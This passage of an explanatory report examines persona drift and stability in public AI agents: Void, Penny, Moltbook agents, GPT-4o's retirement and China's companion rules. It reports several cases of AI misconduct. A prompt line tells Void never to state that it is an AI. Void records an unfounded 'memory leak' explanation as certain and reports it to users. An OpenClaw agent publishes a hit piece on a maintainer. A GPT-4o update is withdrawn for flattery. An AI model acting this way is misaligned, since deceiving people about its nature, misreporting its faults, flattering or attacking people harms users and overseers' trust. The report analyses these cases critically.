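| Persona | No | 4,795 | 5,098 | 6% |
| Rules | Yes | 8,785 | 12,216 | 39% |
| Writing style | Yes | 3,862 | 6,711 | 74% |
| Mood of the network | Yes | 1,393 | 2,572 | 85% |

The persona block gained one passage, explaining that the "Synthesize" messages were free time for reflection and not a fault. Much of the growth in the style guide was clutter, since the guide now held three copies of the same procedure for making announcements. All three were gone 24 minutes later.

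The lock did not cover everything a follower would think of as Void's character. On 7 August the mood block recorded that Pfiffer had permanently banned the emoticon ":3", which Void kept using. By 23 August that line had disappeared, though the style guide still had a general rule against emoticons. Evidently, an instruction may not last if it is stored where the bot can remove it.

Users also got their ideas into the editable blocks. One asked Void to watch for anyone secretly replacing its model with Grok, and this became a standing rule. The style guide kept a user's tip about conveying urgency, although another block described a user of the same name as banned. In July, a joke about moving Void's consciousness into a Coffee-mate container through an NFT became an official protocol, with Pfiffer as the final authority, but the protocol was gone by 23 August.

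Some people were less playful. One offered to "set me free" in return for administrator privileges, which Void's notes describe as an attempt to alter it. Another regularly tried to change its personality, and Void's persona block included an instruction to refuse without saying so. Pfiffer was officially the only administrator, but several rules are credited to the person who ran Luna, another Bluesky agent. Most of those rules were sensible ways to stop the two bots from cluttering threads, but they came from someone Void had no duty to obey.

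The notes also raised a privacy problem. Void's persona block included an instruction not to show one user's file to another, and Pfiffer rejected a tool for analysing people's followers because the followers had not consented. But the copies of Void's memory in his public repository included notes on named users. One note listed a person's taste in music, their complaints about health care and their dog's name.

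### How a guess became a rule

Unlike Frank, Void could look up what it had said, but its notes were sometimes wrong. When a user disputed one of its memories, its rule was to prioritize the user's account and record a hypothesis. This makes it easier for an agent to admit mistakes, but also easier for a user to mislead it by lying confidently.

On 7 August one of Void's memory blocks correctly named Charles Packer and Sarah Wooders as the creators of Letta's software. By 23 August it credited someone else. The two copies of the block don't show whether a user gave Void the wrong name or Void made the mistake itself. The model read the error before every reply and would probably have repeated it to anyone who asked.

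A better-documented error began with a fault in the code. In early August Void repeatedly failed to save notes about users because, according to its log, the code called an undefined function. *CLAUDE.md* warns programmers that tools running in Letta's cloud can't use that function. But on 23 August Void marked a different explanation as confirmed, with a confidence of 1.0. It blamed a "memory leak", a theory that had come up in a debugging conversation with a user in July.

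A memory leak is a bug in which a program fails to release computer memory after using it. It does not cause an agent to forget conversations or a function to be undefined. Void nevertheless wrote a rule to attribute all recurring failures to the leak and to tell users and Pfiffer so, and every new failure then seemed to support that explanation.

Over the next four hours, Void logged a series of "critical" memory failures. In one, it began researching Maslow's hierarchy of needs for a user, then searched its archive and found that it had already published a post on the subject on 6 August. The archive had worked, and the more likely cause was that Void had never crossed the request off its list. Void mentioned this kind of failure in its log, but attributed that to the leak as well.

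A language model without stored notes could have made the same bad guess, but it would have had to make it again each time. Void stored the guess in its memory, where it came to be recorded as a certainty and then as an instruction. An agent that writes so many notes will also store many errors, even if it is usually right. Void's archive grew from 24,481 notes to 30,051 between the two copies, or about 330 a day. If one note in 1,000 were false, Void would add a false note about every three days.

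The README describes a later fix for a related problem. When a conversation gets too long, the software replaces older parts with a summary. Sometimes the summary presented an old request that Void had just found in its archive as a new instruction, and Void acted on it. The fix instructs the summarising model to distinguish old requests found in the archive from new instructions.

### Drift within a conversation

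Pfiffer also tried to control which conversations Void had. After Void had a long exchange with Grok about cosmology and AI, he called it "vapid" and told Void to avoid others like it, particularly with other AIs. He warned that such conversations led towards a "spiritual bliss attractor", a state in which chatbots exchange ever more mystical remarks. He also banned a game in which users rewarded Void with praise, because it might make the bot sycophantic.

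Controlled evidence suggests that he was right to worry about the subject matter. In *The Assistant Axis*, by Lu and colleagues, talk of AI self-awareness moved models away from their assistant character. The researchers found the direction of this movement by subtraction, as in the persona-vector experiments, but they compared a model's activity as an assistant with its activity in many other roles. They also steadied the models by limiting how far their activity could move in that direction.

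The study doesn't show how far Void drifted, because it measured distance from an assistant and Void is supposed to be something else. Void's model also rereads the same persona block before each reply, which should counteract drift. But the study helps explain how an agent's memory can make drift worse. If an ordinary chatbot becomes mystical after 15 turns, the effect ends with the conversation, whereas a mystical conclusion that Void wrote into one of its blocks would have some influence on its next conversation, with someone else.

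Void's notes record a similar case, in which Pfiffer said that one user had been putting "pseudospiritual AI gunk" into its memory. The software's one defence is an option to wipe the conversation history after each notification. This keeps a strange exchange from directly affecting the next one, but it leaves the stored notes in place and makes it harder to continue a conversation naturally.

Void also had an emergency switch, which it was supposed to use if Pfiffer ordered it to or if it noticed a severe problem such as "significant personality drift". The switch is a poor safeguard against gradual drift because the model that has drifted must also detect the drift. Asking Void the same questions at different dates and comparing its answers would be more reliable.

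### "Never state that you are an AI"

The prompt in the copy from 7 August contained an instruction that users should always feel they were talking to a real person and that Void must never state that it was an AI. This was the prompt in use, since it included that morning's time and Void's latest notes. The instruction was still there on 24 August. It is unclear whether or when Pfiffer removed it.

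The line most likely came with the software rather than from him, since PromptHub's *System instructions example for Letta (formerly MemGPT)* has the same wording in a sample prompt for a fictional company's "digital companion".

It had little visible effect, because the rest of the prompt contradicted it. A few lines later, the same instructions referred to "AI models like yourself". The persona block called Void a digital entity and was said to override all other instructions. Void's style guide recommended the phrase "I don't have fingers." In June, Void (2025) had named Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as its language model in *Void*, a description of itself for the repository.

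The line looks more careless than deceptive, but it was still a risk. Changing the model can change which of two conflicting instructions it follows, and Pfiffer did later change Void's model. Someone who asks a stranger in a thread "Are you human?" should not have to depend on which instruction the model follows.

Penny's account, @penny.hailey.at, published a proposal called *AI Agent Disclosure for ATProto*. It would let an agent declare in a standard, machine-readable form that it is an AI, what it can do and how it operates. At present people rely on signs such as a profile's description, which a reader may never see when a single reply appears in a thread. An app could use the declaration to label every reply from an agent, or to hide those replies from people who don't want to talk to bots. This would only work for agents whose operators are honest, but that would include most of the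 bots that people become fond of.

### Penny's freer development

Hailey took nearly the opposite approach to Pfiffer's locked persona. Ted Underwood's essay on Bluesky's agents quotes Hailey as saying the aim was to let Penny "evolve and take the path that they find most interesting". longform.social's *AI Agents on (in?) the Atmosphere* (2026) reports that Penny's profile described her as a "digital daughter" who worked in trust and safety and was "learning every day". She kept her own notes and blog, and had posted nearly 4,000 times by 6 February 2026.

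Drift is not always a failure, since Hailey wanted Penny to change herself. A cheerful emoticon was a fault to correct in Void, but the same habit might be part of Penny's development. A change should be judged by whether followers and the operator would welcome it and whether the agent keeps important limits, such as honesty about being an AI.

It is hard to tell how much Penny has changed, because there are no published copies of her memory to compare with Void's. Void's notes mention an agent at another of Hailey's addresses, @penelope.hailey.at, which was probably Penny. In August 2025 Void recorded that this agent contradicted itself, and attributed this to a smaller language model and to a "lossy migration" that had damaged its memories. The agent had confirmed the migration problem. If that is right, some apparent changes in Penny's character may have come from the migration rather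 than from her pursuing what she found interesting.

### The marionette theatre

In *The marionette theater of AI* (February 2026), the literary scholar Ted Underwood argued that people should judge public agents as they judge theatre. He had set out to write a post against such agents but changed his mind while writing it. He thinks that debates about whether it is wrong to treat a bot as a person get heated because people don't know what they believe about the moral status of nonhumans, and that people find it easier to accept different tastes in puppets.

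Underwood borrows his central idea from the German writer Heinrich von Kleist, who imagined a dancer explaining why marionettes dance better than people. A human performer is always slightly self-conscious, and the audience can see it, whereas a marionette has no self outside its role. Similarly, a person with a charming online persona will sooner or later be grumpy or dull, while an agent made only of words can stay in character completely.

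Void is his example of success. It has an abstract vocabulary, uses no emoji and reminds him of Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek*. He often can't tell whether it is being naive or passive-aggressive, which he finds funny. He thinks agents fail when they post at length about their journey towards consciousness, which he compares to an actor stopping the play to talk about having a bad day. He considers Penny fairly restrained in this respect.

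In posts that Underwood reproduces, Eugene Vinitsky called it "fairly distasteful" and "vaguely parasitic" for bots to pretend to be human and have feelings. Daniel Lowd enjoyed the mixture of people and bots on Bluesky and compared it to *Sesame Street*, where humans and puppets get along and learn together. When Underwood captured the posts, Lowd's had 123 likes and Vinitsky's first had 81. Both views had supporters, but the like counts don't establish which was more popular because different people saw each post.

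Underwood's argument explains well why a narrow, artificial persona can be more enjoyable than one that imitates a full human life. Such a persona also suits the technology, because a model can maintain a few strong habits of style more easily than a consistent biography. But the marionette comparison fits Void badly, because stateful agents do have something apart from their role, and it sometimes affects the performance. Void's files show lost notes, a banned emoticon that kept coming back and an operator who complained about who Void associated with.

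He also dismisses Vinitsky's objection too quickly by treating it as a matter of taste. Theatre is harmless partly because the audience knows it is watching a play. A bot that claims to be lonely is deceiving anyone who thinks it is a person, however well it performs. Even people who know it is a bot may feel obliged to comfort it, and companion apps have used that feeling to keep users from leaving. Vinitsky's objection therefore applies most strongly to agents that hide what they are or ask for care, and only weakly to Void's dry remarks about data.

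### Fondness, new models and the present

Void's followers showed their fondness mostly through jokes and favours. After one user offered to build it a robotic hand, others suggested a cup holder, a potato peeler and feathers for tickling, and Pfiffer asked for a small gun. A few people asked about Void's well-being or how Pfiffer treated it. The maker of umbra, a bot based on Void's code, explained in *Building umbra* that they liked Void and wanted their own version to adjust. This resembles affection for a mascot or a local character. The notes from August contain no examples of users going to Void for comfort or being distressed when it failed, though a bot with its manner would not attract many people who wanted comfort.

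Other users wanted less contact with Void, and Bluesky let them block it. Void's notes show that a block kept a person's mentions from reaching it. But the software loaded whole threads without checking for blocks, so Void could still read that person's posts when somebody else brought it into the conversation. The notes don't show how many people had blocked Void.

According to *Void 2*, a post from a related account, Pfiffer later moved Void to Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The new design had several "shards", which shared a persona and core memory but worked on different conversations. In *Technical Analysis of the Void Entity*, a post from its main account, Void had claimed that its memory, not its language model, made it the same individual. This claim is part of the character, not a finding. The shards make it harder to accept, since each would have the same core memory and an equal right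 to call itself Void.

Void's voice seems to have lasted. In August 2025 its persona block described it as "optimized for high-efficiency information transfer". On 8 February 2026 the main account told a user that its communication was "optimized for high-density information transfer". One post is a small sample, and it is unclear which model wrote it, but Underwood and others recognised the same stiff, analytical character that a user had mocked the previous August as a "stick up the ass scientist". The most likely reason is that the model rereads a locked persona description every time.

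Both Void and Penny were active in February 2026. Neither Pfiffer nor Hailey seems to have announced a shutdown since then, but there is little evidence of how either agent has fared later in the year.

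## Moltbook: measuring persona stability across many agents

Void and Penny are only two agents, and each has an attentive developer, so their histories can't show how stable agents' personas usually are. Moltbook, a forum Matt Schlicht opened on 28 January 2026, gave researchers a much larger sample. People can read the forum, but only AI agents are supposed to post, comment and vote in its topic communities, called "submolts". One study of the forum found that agents barely change over time, and another found that they move away from their stated personas.

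### How an agent takes part

Most Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, a free program that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released in November 2025 under another name. It runs continuously on the agent owner's computer, connects a language model to messaging apps and other tools, and prompts the model at regular intervals.

The persona specification is a text file, SOUL.md, which OpenClaw adds to the system prompt at the start of each session. Wilson and colleagues reproduce the default version, which begins "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." Under this version, the agent should have opinions, be careful with anything public, and keep its files up to date, because they are its only memory between sessions. It should also tell the user if it changes SOUL.md. An OpenClaw agent can therefore rewrite its own persona unless its owner prevents it, whereas Void's persona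 block was locked.

To join Moltbook, an owner installs a set of instructions. The agent then regularly downloads a file called heartbeat.md from Moltbook's server and works through it as a checklist, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. Moltbook can therefore change the behaviour of every agent at once. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) compared 41 archived copies of the platform's instruction files with what agents did before and after each change. When Moltbook capped the activity of new agents on 8 February, their average number of first-day actions fell from 33 to 4. Agents ignored softer advice, such as to upvote good posts, until it became a step in the checklist. Some of an agent's behaviour on Moltbook therefore comes from the platform rather than from its owner or persona.

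### A security failure and a sale to Meta

Moltbook became famous within days, largely through screenshots of agents discussing their own consciousness, founding a lobster-themed religion and denouncing humanity. At the end of January, journalists reported that an unsecured database allowed anyone to take over any agent. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and reset every agent's access key. The exposed data also showed that its 1.5 million registered agents belonged to only about 17,000 people. In February, Moltbook began requiring agents to solve a garbled maths puzzle before a post appeared. The puzzle is easy for a language model and slow for a person, but a person can get past it by giving it to an AI.

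Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March 2026 for an undisclosed price and moved its team into Meta Superintelligence Labs. In June the site listed 2.9 million registered agents, about 207,000 of them with a verified human owner. It is still running in December 2026. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026, revised in October) counted about 185,000 active agents, which had written more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments.

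Few of those agents lasted long. Zerhoudi and colleagues followed the site for its first 40 days and found that, of the 53,809 agents that had acted at least five times, 92.7% had gone silent by two days before the end. The large observational studies of personas all date from this early period, before or just as Meta took over, so they cover only weeks, while XiaoIce and Replika have run for years.

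### Thirteen agents for one week

Besides observing other people's agents, Wilson and colleagues put thirteen of their own on Moltbook in the spring of 2026, varying one part of the set-up at a time. One control agent used OpenClaw's default files and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Of the others, four had different personality files, four had different language models, and four had different working rules. The rules either gave an agent a lot of freedom or required strict caution, and either kept its memory or wiped it between sessions.

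A timer started a session for each agent every 20 minutes for a week, though rate limits and crashes reduced the total to about 400 sessions per agent. In each session, the agent replied to comments on its own posts, read the 25 newest posts, commented on some of them, voted, and posted if it had something to say. For each agent, the researchers measured the average length of its posts and comments, counted the communities it wrote in, and counted question marks and phrases of disagreement, such as "however" and "I disagree", as a percentage of sentences.

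| Agent | What differed from the control | Words per post or comment | Questions | Disagreement | Communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | – | 92 | 7.8% | 10.8% | 8 |
| Oracle | Personality | 9 | 0% | 3.2% | 5 |
| Explainer | Personality | 261 | 6.2% | 10.6% | 9 |
| Contrarian | Personality | 122 | 23.4% | 32.7% | 7 |
| Mirror | Personality | 84 | 4.8% | 7.7% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Model | 216 | 2.1% | 16.3% | 5 |
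| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Model | 191 | 1.6% | 20.2% | 1 |
| GPT 5.4 | Model | 96 | 0% | 15.4% | 1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Model | 144 | 2.6% | 13.6% | 6 |
| Maverick | Free, with memory | 89 | 18.6% | 6.3% | 8 |
| Sentinel | Cautious, with memory | 85 | 5.0% | 4.8% | 4 |
| Drifter | Free, no memory | 66 | 5.1% | 5.8% | 5 |
| Ghost | Cautious, no memory | 93 | 5.3% | 7.0% | 11 |

The average length of the agents' text ranged from 9 to 261 words across personality files, but only from 92 to 216 across models and from 66 to 93 across rules. Wilson and colleagues conclude that personality is the strongest influence on how an agent behaves.

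But two of the personality files more or less specified the length. Oracle's file told it to favor one precise sentence over a paragraph and to ask no questions, and it asked none. Explainer's file told it to unpack every idea fully in long, structured answers. The other two files didn't set a length, and those agents averaged 84 and 122 words, a much narrower range than the different models produced. So the experiment shows that agents follow instructions about length very well, but not that personality affects length more than the choice of model does when the file leaves length open.

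The comparison of models is also flawed because the agents received different timed prompts. The control agent's prompt was to engage "per your SOUL.md personality", while the prompt for the four agents with other models was only to engage with the platform. Some of the difference between Gemini and the other models may come from that wording.

With only one agent per condition, it is also hard to tell a real effect from chance. Ghost was told to be cautious about joining communities, yet it wrote in eleven, more than any other agent. The researchers suggest that without a memory it couldn't form a habit of returning to the same places. But Drifter had no memory either, and it wrote in only five, fewer than Maverick, which had the same freedom and kept its memory. Perhaps memory and caution interact, or perhaps a second Ghost would have written in far fewer communities. Running five copies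 of each agent would have been an easy way to settle this.

Contrarian provides the clearest evidence that a personality file affects an agent's manner. It disagreed three times as often as the control, which used the same model and checklist. Although its file included an instruction to disagree, the result still matters for public agents because Contrarian kept disagreeing on a live site, where thousands of strangers' agents might have led it to adopt the usual tone.

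The experiment measured differences between agents, though, not how steady each agent was. Wilson and colleagues report averages for the whole week, so their table would not show it if Oracle's average had risen from 4 words on Monday to 14 by Sunday.

### Do agents drift?

Li and colleagues measured change over time by using a cosine measure to compare each agent's early and late posts. Drift was generally modest, and agents that posted more drifted less. The agents did not drift in a common direction, and they were as likely to move away from the forum's average post as towards it.

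The researchers then tested two ways other agents might have influenced an agent's posts. If votes mattered, an agent's next ten posts should resemble the highest-scoring of its last ten more than the lowest-scoring. They didn't, and randomly shuffling the scores produced similar results. If conversation mattered, an agent that commented on a post should write more like that post afterwards. The researchers compared the agent's 20 posts before such a comment with the 20 after it, and found no more change than when they ran the same comparison with posts the agent had never commented on. Both results held for wording and for meaning.

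Li and colleagues suggest that active agents settle on a consistent persona early, but chance variation in small samples could produce the same pattern. Suppose that any two posts by an agent have a similarity of s, whenever it wrote them, so that nothing about the agent is changing. If each half of its history contains n posts, the similarity between the two averages is roughly

n·s / (1 + (n − 1)·s)

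With s at 0.3, an agent with ten posts (n = 5) has a similarity of 0.68 and an apparent drift of 0.32, while an agent with 200 posts has an apparent drift of 0.02, even though neither agent's persona changes. The result for active agents therefore doesn't show that activity steadies a persona, though it does count against large changes in what the busiest agents wrote about. The other two tests are more convincing because they use shuffled votes and comparison posts, so chance affects both sides of each comparison equally.

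### Do agents match their own descriptions?

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents write about the interests described in their profiles. They combined ten public datasets covering 148,335 agents, about a million posts and three million comments from the forum's first month. For agents with a profile description of at least 50 characters, they scored how similar each post or comment was in meaning to the description.

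As a baseline, they also paired descriptions at random with other agents' writing. Only 5% of these random pairs scored above 0.698, compared with 5.8% of posts and 11.0% of comments paired with their own author's description. By this test, posts matched their author's description hardly more often than chance would predict, and comments matched about twice as often.

Feng and colleagues conclude that declared interests do not drive the great majority of what agents write. That conclusion is too strong, because the threshold for a match is very strict. A gardener's post about a wet spring might well score 0.6 against the description "I love growing vegetables" and so not count as a match. The low share of matching posts does suggest that the link between declared interests and posts is weak.

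Agents' posts also matched their descriptions less over time. Among agents active for at least a week, the running average similarity fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 on the seventh. After their most upvoted post, 71% of 9,214 agents wrote posts that were less like their descriptions than before, and the average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256. Feng and colleagues interpret this as rewards drawing agents away from their personas.

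The second fall may have little to do with rewards. In the dataset, 57.2% of posts were short lines of code for creating units of a crypto token rather than conversation. About 356,000 of them appeared on 9 February, when they made up 96% of all posts. The description of the upvote test doesn't mention excluding them. If ordinary posts scored 0.40 against an agent's description and token posts scored 0.10, a rise in token posts from 18% of the agent's output before its most popular post to 48% afterwards would lower its average score from 0.346 to 0.256. That is almost exactly the reported fall, and it would require no change in how the agent wrote ordinary posts. These shares are invented, but the burst on 9 February makes a similar shift quite likely.

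Even without the token posts, a change after an agent's most popular post may not be a response to the votes. Many newcomers to a forum start by introducing themselves, in posts that naturally resemble a profile. The test included agents with as few as three posts, so for some of them the posts "before" may have been a single introduction. Feng and colleagues could have checked this by splitting each history at a random date and seeing whether the match fell just as much. Li and colleagues did a similar check by shuffling the votes, which makes their finding that votes had no effect more trustworthy.

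*The Moltbook Files* (2026), another dataset paper, later stretched the finding further by citing MoltNet for the claim that agents drift from their assigned roles towards the broader behaviour in their training data. Feng and colleagues measured how far posts were from the descriptions, not what the posts were moving towards.

Zerhoudi and colleagues compared profiles with posts on a larger scale, using 108,490 profiles and 1.3 million posts. They found that 97.9% of agents never posted in a community that matched the topic of their profile, and that the words in an agent's profile and its posts overlapped by only 2.3%.

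Neither figure is a good test of a persona. One community, called General, held 63% of all posts, and every code example in Moltbook's instruction files used it. An agent devoted to chess that followed those examples and wrote about chess in General would count as a mismatch. The chess community itself contained discussion of other subjects but none of chess.

The word overlap will be low whenever a profile is much shorter than the posts. It is the number of different words that the profile and posts share, divided by the number of different words in both combined. If a profile has ten different words and the posts use 400, including all ten, the overlap is 10/400, or 2.5%. So a figure of 2.3% is about what one would expect from an agent that matched its short profile perfectly. The fairest comparison would again be with the overlap between the agent's posts and another agent's profile.

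The profiles were very similar. Of all agents, 62% described themselves in terms of AI or technology, and 18% as helpers or assistants. A line such as "a helpful AI assistant" fits almost anything an agent might write, so it hardly helps predict what the agent will write.

### Steady but unlike the label

An agent can be very steady and still not resemble its written description, because drift measures how much its later posts differ from its earlier ones, while persona match measures how closely its posts fit the description.

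An agent's profile could mention only astronomy while, in both February and March, a quarter of its posts are about astronomy and the rest are about the nature of memory. If the first number represents astronomy and the second represents memory, its profile is (1, 0) and its average post is (0.25, 0.75) in both months. Its drift is therefore zero, but the cosine similarity between its profile and its average post is 1/√10, or about 0.32, and will stay there as long as the proportions don't change.

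Such a gap has ordinary explanations. The public profile and SOUL.md are separate texts, and the observational studies could read only the profiles. An owner may write a careful SOUL.md and a throwaway profile, or leave the default SOUL.md in place and invent an exciting profile. The model also tends towards certain subjects, and agents on the same forum read many of the same posts. A persona can also show in manner rather than subject. If Contrarian argued about philosophy one day and databases the next, it would look unfocused to someone comparing topics, but a reader would recognise it at once.

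This explains most of the apparent conflict. Wilson and colleagues found that personality files matter, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found that profiles don't, but they studied different texts. Low drift is also compatible with the weak match between profiles and posts in MoltNet. But that match also fell over time, which does conflict with the modest drift that Li and colleagues found. Introductions and token posts could account for much of the fall, which was small over the first week anyway.

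On average, the busier agents kept to roughly the same mix of subjects for a few weeks, which is a fairly weak kind of stability. Nobody has shown that they kept the same voice or would behave the same way under pressure.

### How much of it did people write?

All these studies treat an agent's posts as its own. If people dictated many of them, a change of subject might reflect the owner's mood that day. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) tried to use timing to distinguish agents' own posts from those influenced by people. OpenClaw agents originally checked Moltbook every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals, and a person stepping in would make them less regular.

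The coefficient of variation measures how irregularly an agent posts. It is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours scores 0.18. An agent that posts several times within half an hour and then waits most of a day scores well over 1. Ning Li treated agents scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5 and 54.8% scored above 1.

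Those percentages are much less certain than they look, because an agent doesn't have to post each time it checks the forum. If it posts at random on a share p of its checks, its score will be about √(1 − p). An agent that posts on one check in four scores 0.87 with no human involved, and it would have to post on more than three checks in four to score below 0.5. The test therefore counts most autonomous agents that often check without posting as doubtful.

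The shutdown could push an agent's score higher still. An agent with 19 gaps of exactly 4 hours between posts and one of 44 hours, caused by Moltbook's outage, would score about 1.45. That would put it firmly in the "human" group unless the calculation excluded the outage. On 5 February Moltbook also shortened the checking interval from several hours to 30 minutes, which would make the timing of an agent that followed the instructions look irregular too.

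Zerhoudi and colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion from irregular timing. Of the 100 most active agents still running at the end of their study, 99 had irregular timing, with typical gaps of less than four minutes and often less than a second. No person types that fast, so they took the bursts as a sign of automated scripts. A person may have written the script, but writing a script is a different kind of influence from dictating a post.

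Ning Li's main check on the method was the shutdown, since owners had to reconnect their agents afterwards. The paper reports that irregular agents came back first, making up 87.7% of those posting in the first six hours. Elsewhere it contradicts this account, explaining that nearly half of the agents posting in the first few days after the restart were regular because such agents needed no manual help and returned before the human-run ones. Timing also didn't correlate with signs of promotion or other human purposes in the posts.

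The paper is more persuasive about particular posts. Ning Li traced six kinds of content that had attracted attention and found that none began with a clearly regular agent. The lobster religion started with an announcement that its church was open and 63 "Prophet seats" remained, which sounds like something a person wrote for fun. Posts hostile to humanity fell from 0.43% of all posts before the shutdown to 0.06% after it. Agents' habit of writing about "my human" probably came from Moltbook's instructions, which suggested sharing something the agent had helped its human with. Four accounts produced 32% of the comments collected, nearly all on one day, apparently in one coordinated campaign.

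The number of people behind the agents is also uncertain. The leaked database implied about 88 agents per owner. Zerhoudi and colleagues found almost exactly one agent for each linked X account and concluded that there were no bot farms. But 71% of those X accounts had a default picture and no biography. One person can easily open many such accounts, so the one-to-one match doesn't show that each agent had a different owner.

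Nobody knows what share of Moltbook's posts humans wrote. People probably started many of the most famous posts, and models probably generated most of the ordinary ones on human instructions. A screenshot of an agent declaring war on humanity therefore provides almost no evidence of the agent's persona. Wilson and colleagues' small experiment has an advantage over the studies of a million posts because the researchers knew what their agents had been told.

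### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

One claim that an OpenClaw agent changed its own character involves an agent that published a blog post in 2026 attacking Scott Shambaugh, a software maintainer. Shambaugh then wrote about the attack on his own blog in "An AI agent published a hit piece on me".

Wilson and colleagues cite the case as documented personality drift in an agent that could edit its own SOUL.md, and they locked their own agents' files because of it. But a hostile post alone is not evidence that the agent had edited its file.

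A combative file could lead to such a post no matter who wrote the file. Contrarian's results show how much more argumentative a file can make an agent, though Contrarian's file also included an instruction never to attack anyone personally.

A dated history of SOUL.md would show when each line appeared, and the agent's logs would show whether the agent or the operator had added it. Under OpenClaw's default instructions, an agent should report any change to the file, but an owner who rarely reads the messages could easily miss the report, and an edit could remove the instruction.

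Even a complete history would not prove that an edit caused the attack. Someone would also have to run copies of the agent in the same situation many times, some with the original file and some with the edited one, and count how often each published an attack. If agents with the original file did so nearly as often, the cause would lie more in the model or the rest of the set-up. The default file has a line telling the agent to ask before acting publicly when in doubt, so removing that line could matter as much as adding defiant instructions.

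Self-editing is therefore only a plausible cause. A locked SOUL.md would rule it out as the explanation for an attack of this kind, but an operator could write and lock a combative file that led to the same post. In either case, an operator who reads posts before they go up has a chance to stop the attack.

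## The withdrawals of GPT-4o, Chinese companion characters and Character.AI

Operators can end a character as well as change it. OpenAI removed its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT in August 2025 because it had a newer one, and Chinese technology companies closed companion characters in July 2026, when new rules took effect. Character.AI, an app whose users made its characters, filed for bankruptcy that October, and its future now depends on a sale. Hobbyists had shut down bots before, but these services had millions of users, some of whom talked to their characters for hours a day.

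### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

GPT-4o was a general-purpose model without a name or life story of its own, but some users gave it both. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes users who had named it Rui, Hugh and Solace, including one who wrote that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui".

On 6 and 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Within hours, thousands of people posted petitions and complaints, many under the hashtag #Keep4o. A student told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, Altman acknowledged the complaints and OpenAI restored GPT-4o as a "legacy" option.

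OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates demand, because free users could not choose GPT-4o. Even so, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is hundreds of thousands of people.

OpenAI had repeatedly updated the model they wanted to keep, and in April 2025 it withdrew one GPT-4o update for being too flattering. Someone who had talked to Rui for a year had therefore talked to several versions of him, perhaps without noticing.

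### What the protesters had lost

Lai collected 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read them all and labelled them using ten codes, and a post could have more than one. About 13% of the posts (192) showed that the writer depended on GPT-4o for work, and 27% (402) showed attachment to it as a companion. About a third showed at least one of these, and 93 posts showed both.

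People who depended on GPT-4o for work had learned its quirks and built routines around its answers. One user, who called the model a partner in a creative business, described its removal without notice as a huge blow. A better model might eventually make up for that loss, but it would be much less help to the person who called Hugh their "best AI friend" and wished they could have said goodbye. Others wrote that GPT-4o calmed them when they were depressed. The posts therefore contain two of De Freitas's signs of attachment, comfort-seeking and distress at separation.

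The posts came from only 381 accounts, an average of nearly four each. Everyone who used the hashtag was taking part in a campaign, which gave them a reason to describe their loss as strongly as possible. Lai acknowledges both problems. Like other collections of posts, this one can't show how many users felt the same.

The reaction may also have differed between countries. In a set of 150 Japanese and English posts from 8 and 9 August, the Japanese posts mostly described loss and showed more attachment, while the English posts contained more anger, criticism and memes. The sample was small and came from several platforms, so the difference may reflect where people posted as much as their language.

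### Did losing the choice turn grief into protest?

OpenAI had removed the option to pick GPT-4o, and many users objected to that as much as to GPT-5 itself. Lai tested whether posts about losing this choice were more likely to make claims about users' rights. Lai used a program that searched each post for set phrases, scored how strongly the post described the loss of choice, and checked for two kinds of protest, one about rights and consent and the other about grief and betrayal.

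| How the post described the loss of choice | Posts | Protest about rights | Protest about the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all, or only indirectly | 1,410 | 14.9% | 13.6% |
| Explicitly | 41 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| As coercion, with words like "forced" | 31 | 51.6% | 12.9% |

These figures can't support Lai's claim that the loss of choice was a key catalyst of the protest. The whole difference comes from 31 posts, 16 of which protested about rights, and a few prolific users could have written most of them. Users who write that a company "forced" something on them are also already close to writing about rights. Since the posters were all reacting to the same removal, the study compares different ways of writing about it, not people who had a choice with people who didn't. Lai does caution that the results are only associations.

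The Replika researchers' experiment is better evidence that choice matters, because an option to return to the old companion reduced expected mourning. Lai, however, found no clear link between lost choice and grief. Both findings could be true if having a way back comforts people but those without one don't write about their grief in terms of choice.

Lai also offers an explanation of why so few protesters talked about moving to another service, drawing on the communication researcher Jaime Banks, who studied users of Soulmate, a companion app that closed in 2023. Users who thought of their companion as an idea could try to "reincarnate" it elsewhere, while those who thought it existed only in that app mourned a death. Lai thinks #Keep4o users saw GPT-4o in the second way, so protest was their only option. That fits the remark about Rui, but another, simpler explanation is that OpenAI could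 restore the model whenever it liked, and did so within days, so users had little reason to start rebuilding a companion elsewhere that week.

### China's rules on humanlike AI

On 10 April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other departments issued interim rules that took effect on 15 July. Under Article 2, in the Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026), the rules apply to public services that provide continuous emotional interaction by using AI to imitate a person's character, way of thinking and communication style. The purposes in Article 1 include the healthy development of such services, national security, the public interest and the lawful rights of citizens.

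The rules bar services that "induce emotional dependence or harm real-life relationships", according to Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026). ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) adds that companies may not manipulate users' feelings in ways that lead to questionable decisions, or generate content that might trigger extreme emotions or unhealthy habits in children. Companies must warn users against relying too heavily on a companion and may not design a service to replace social contact.

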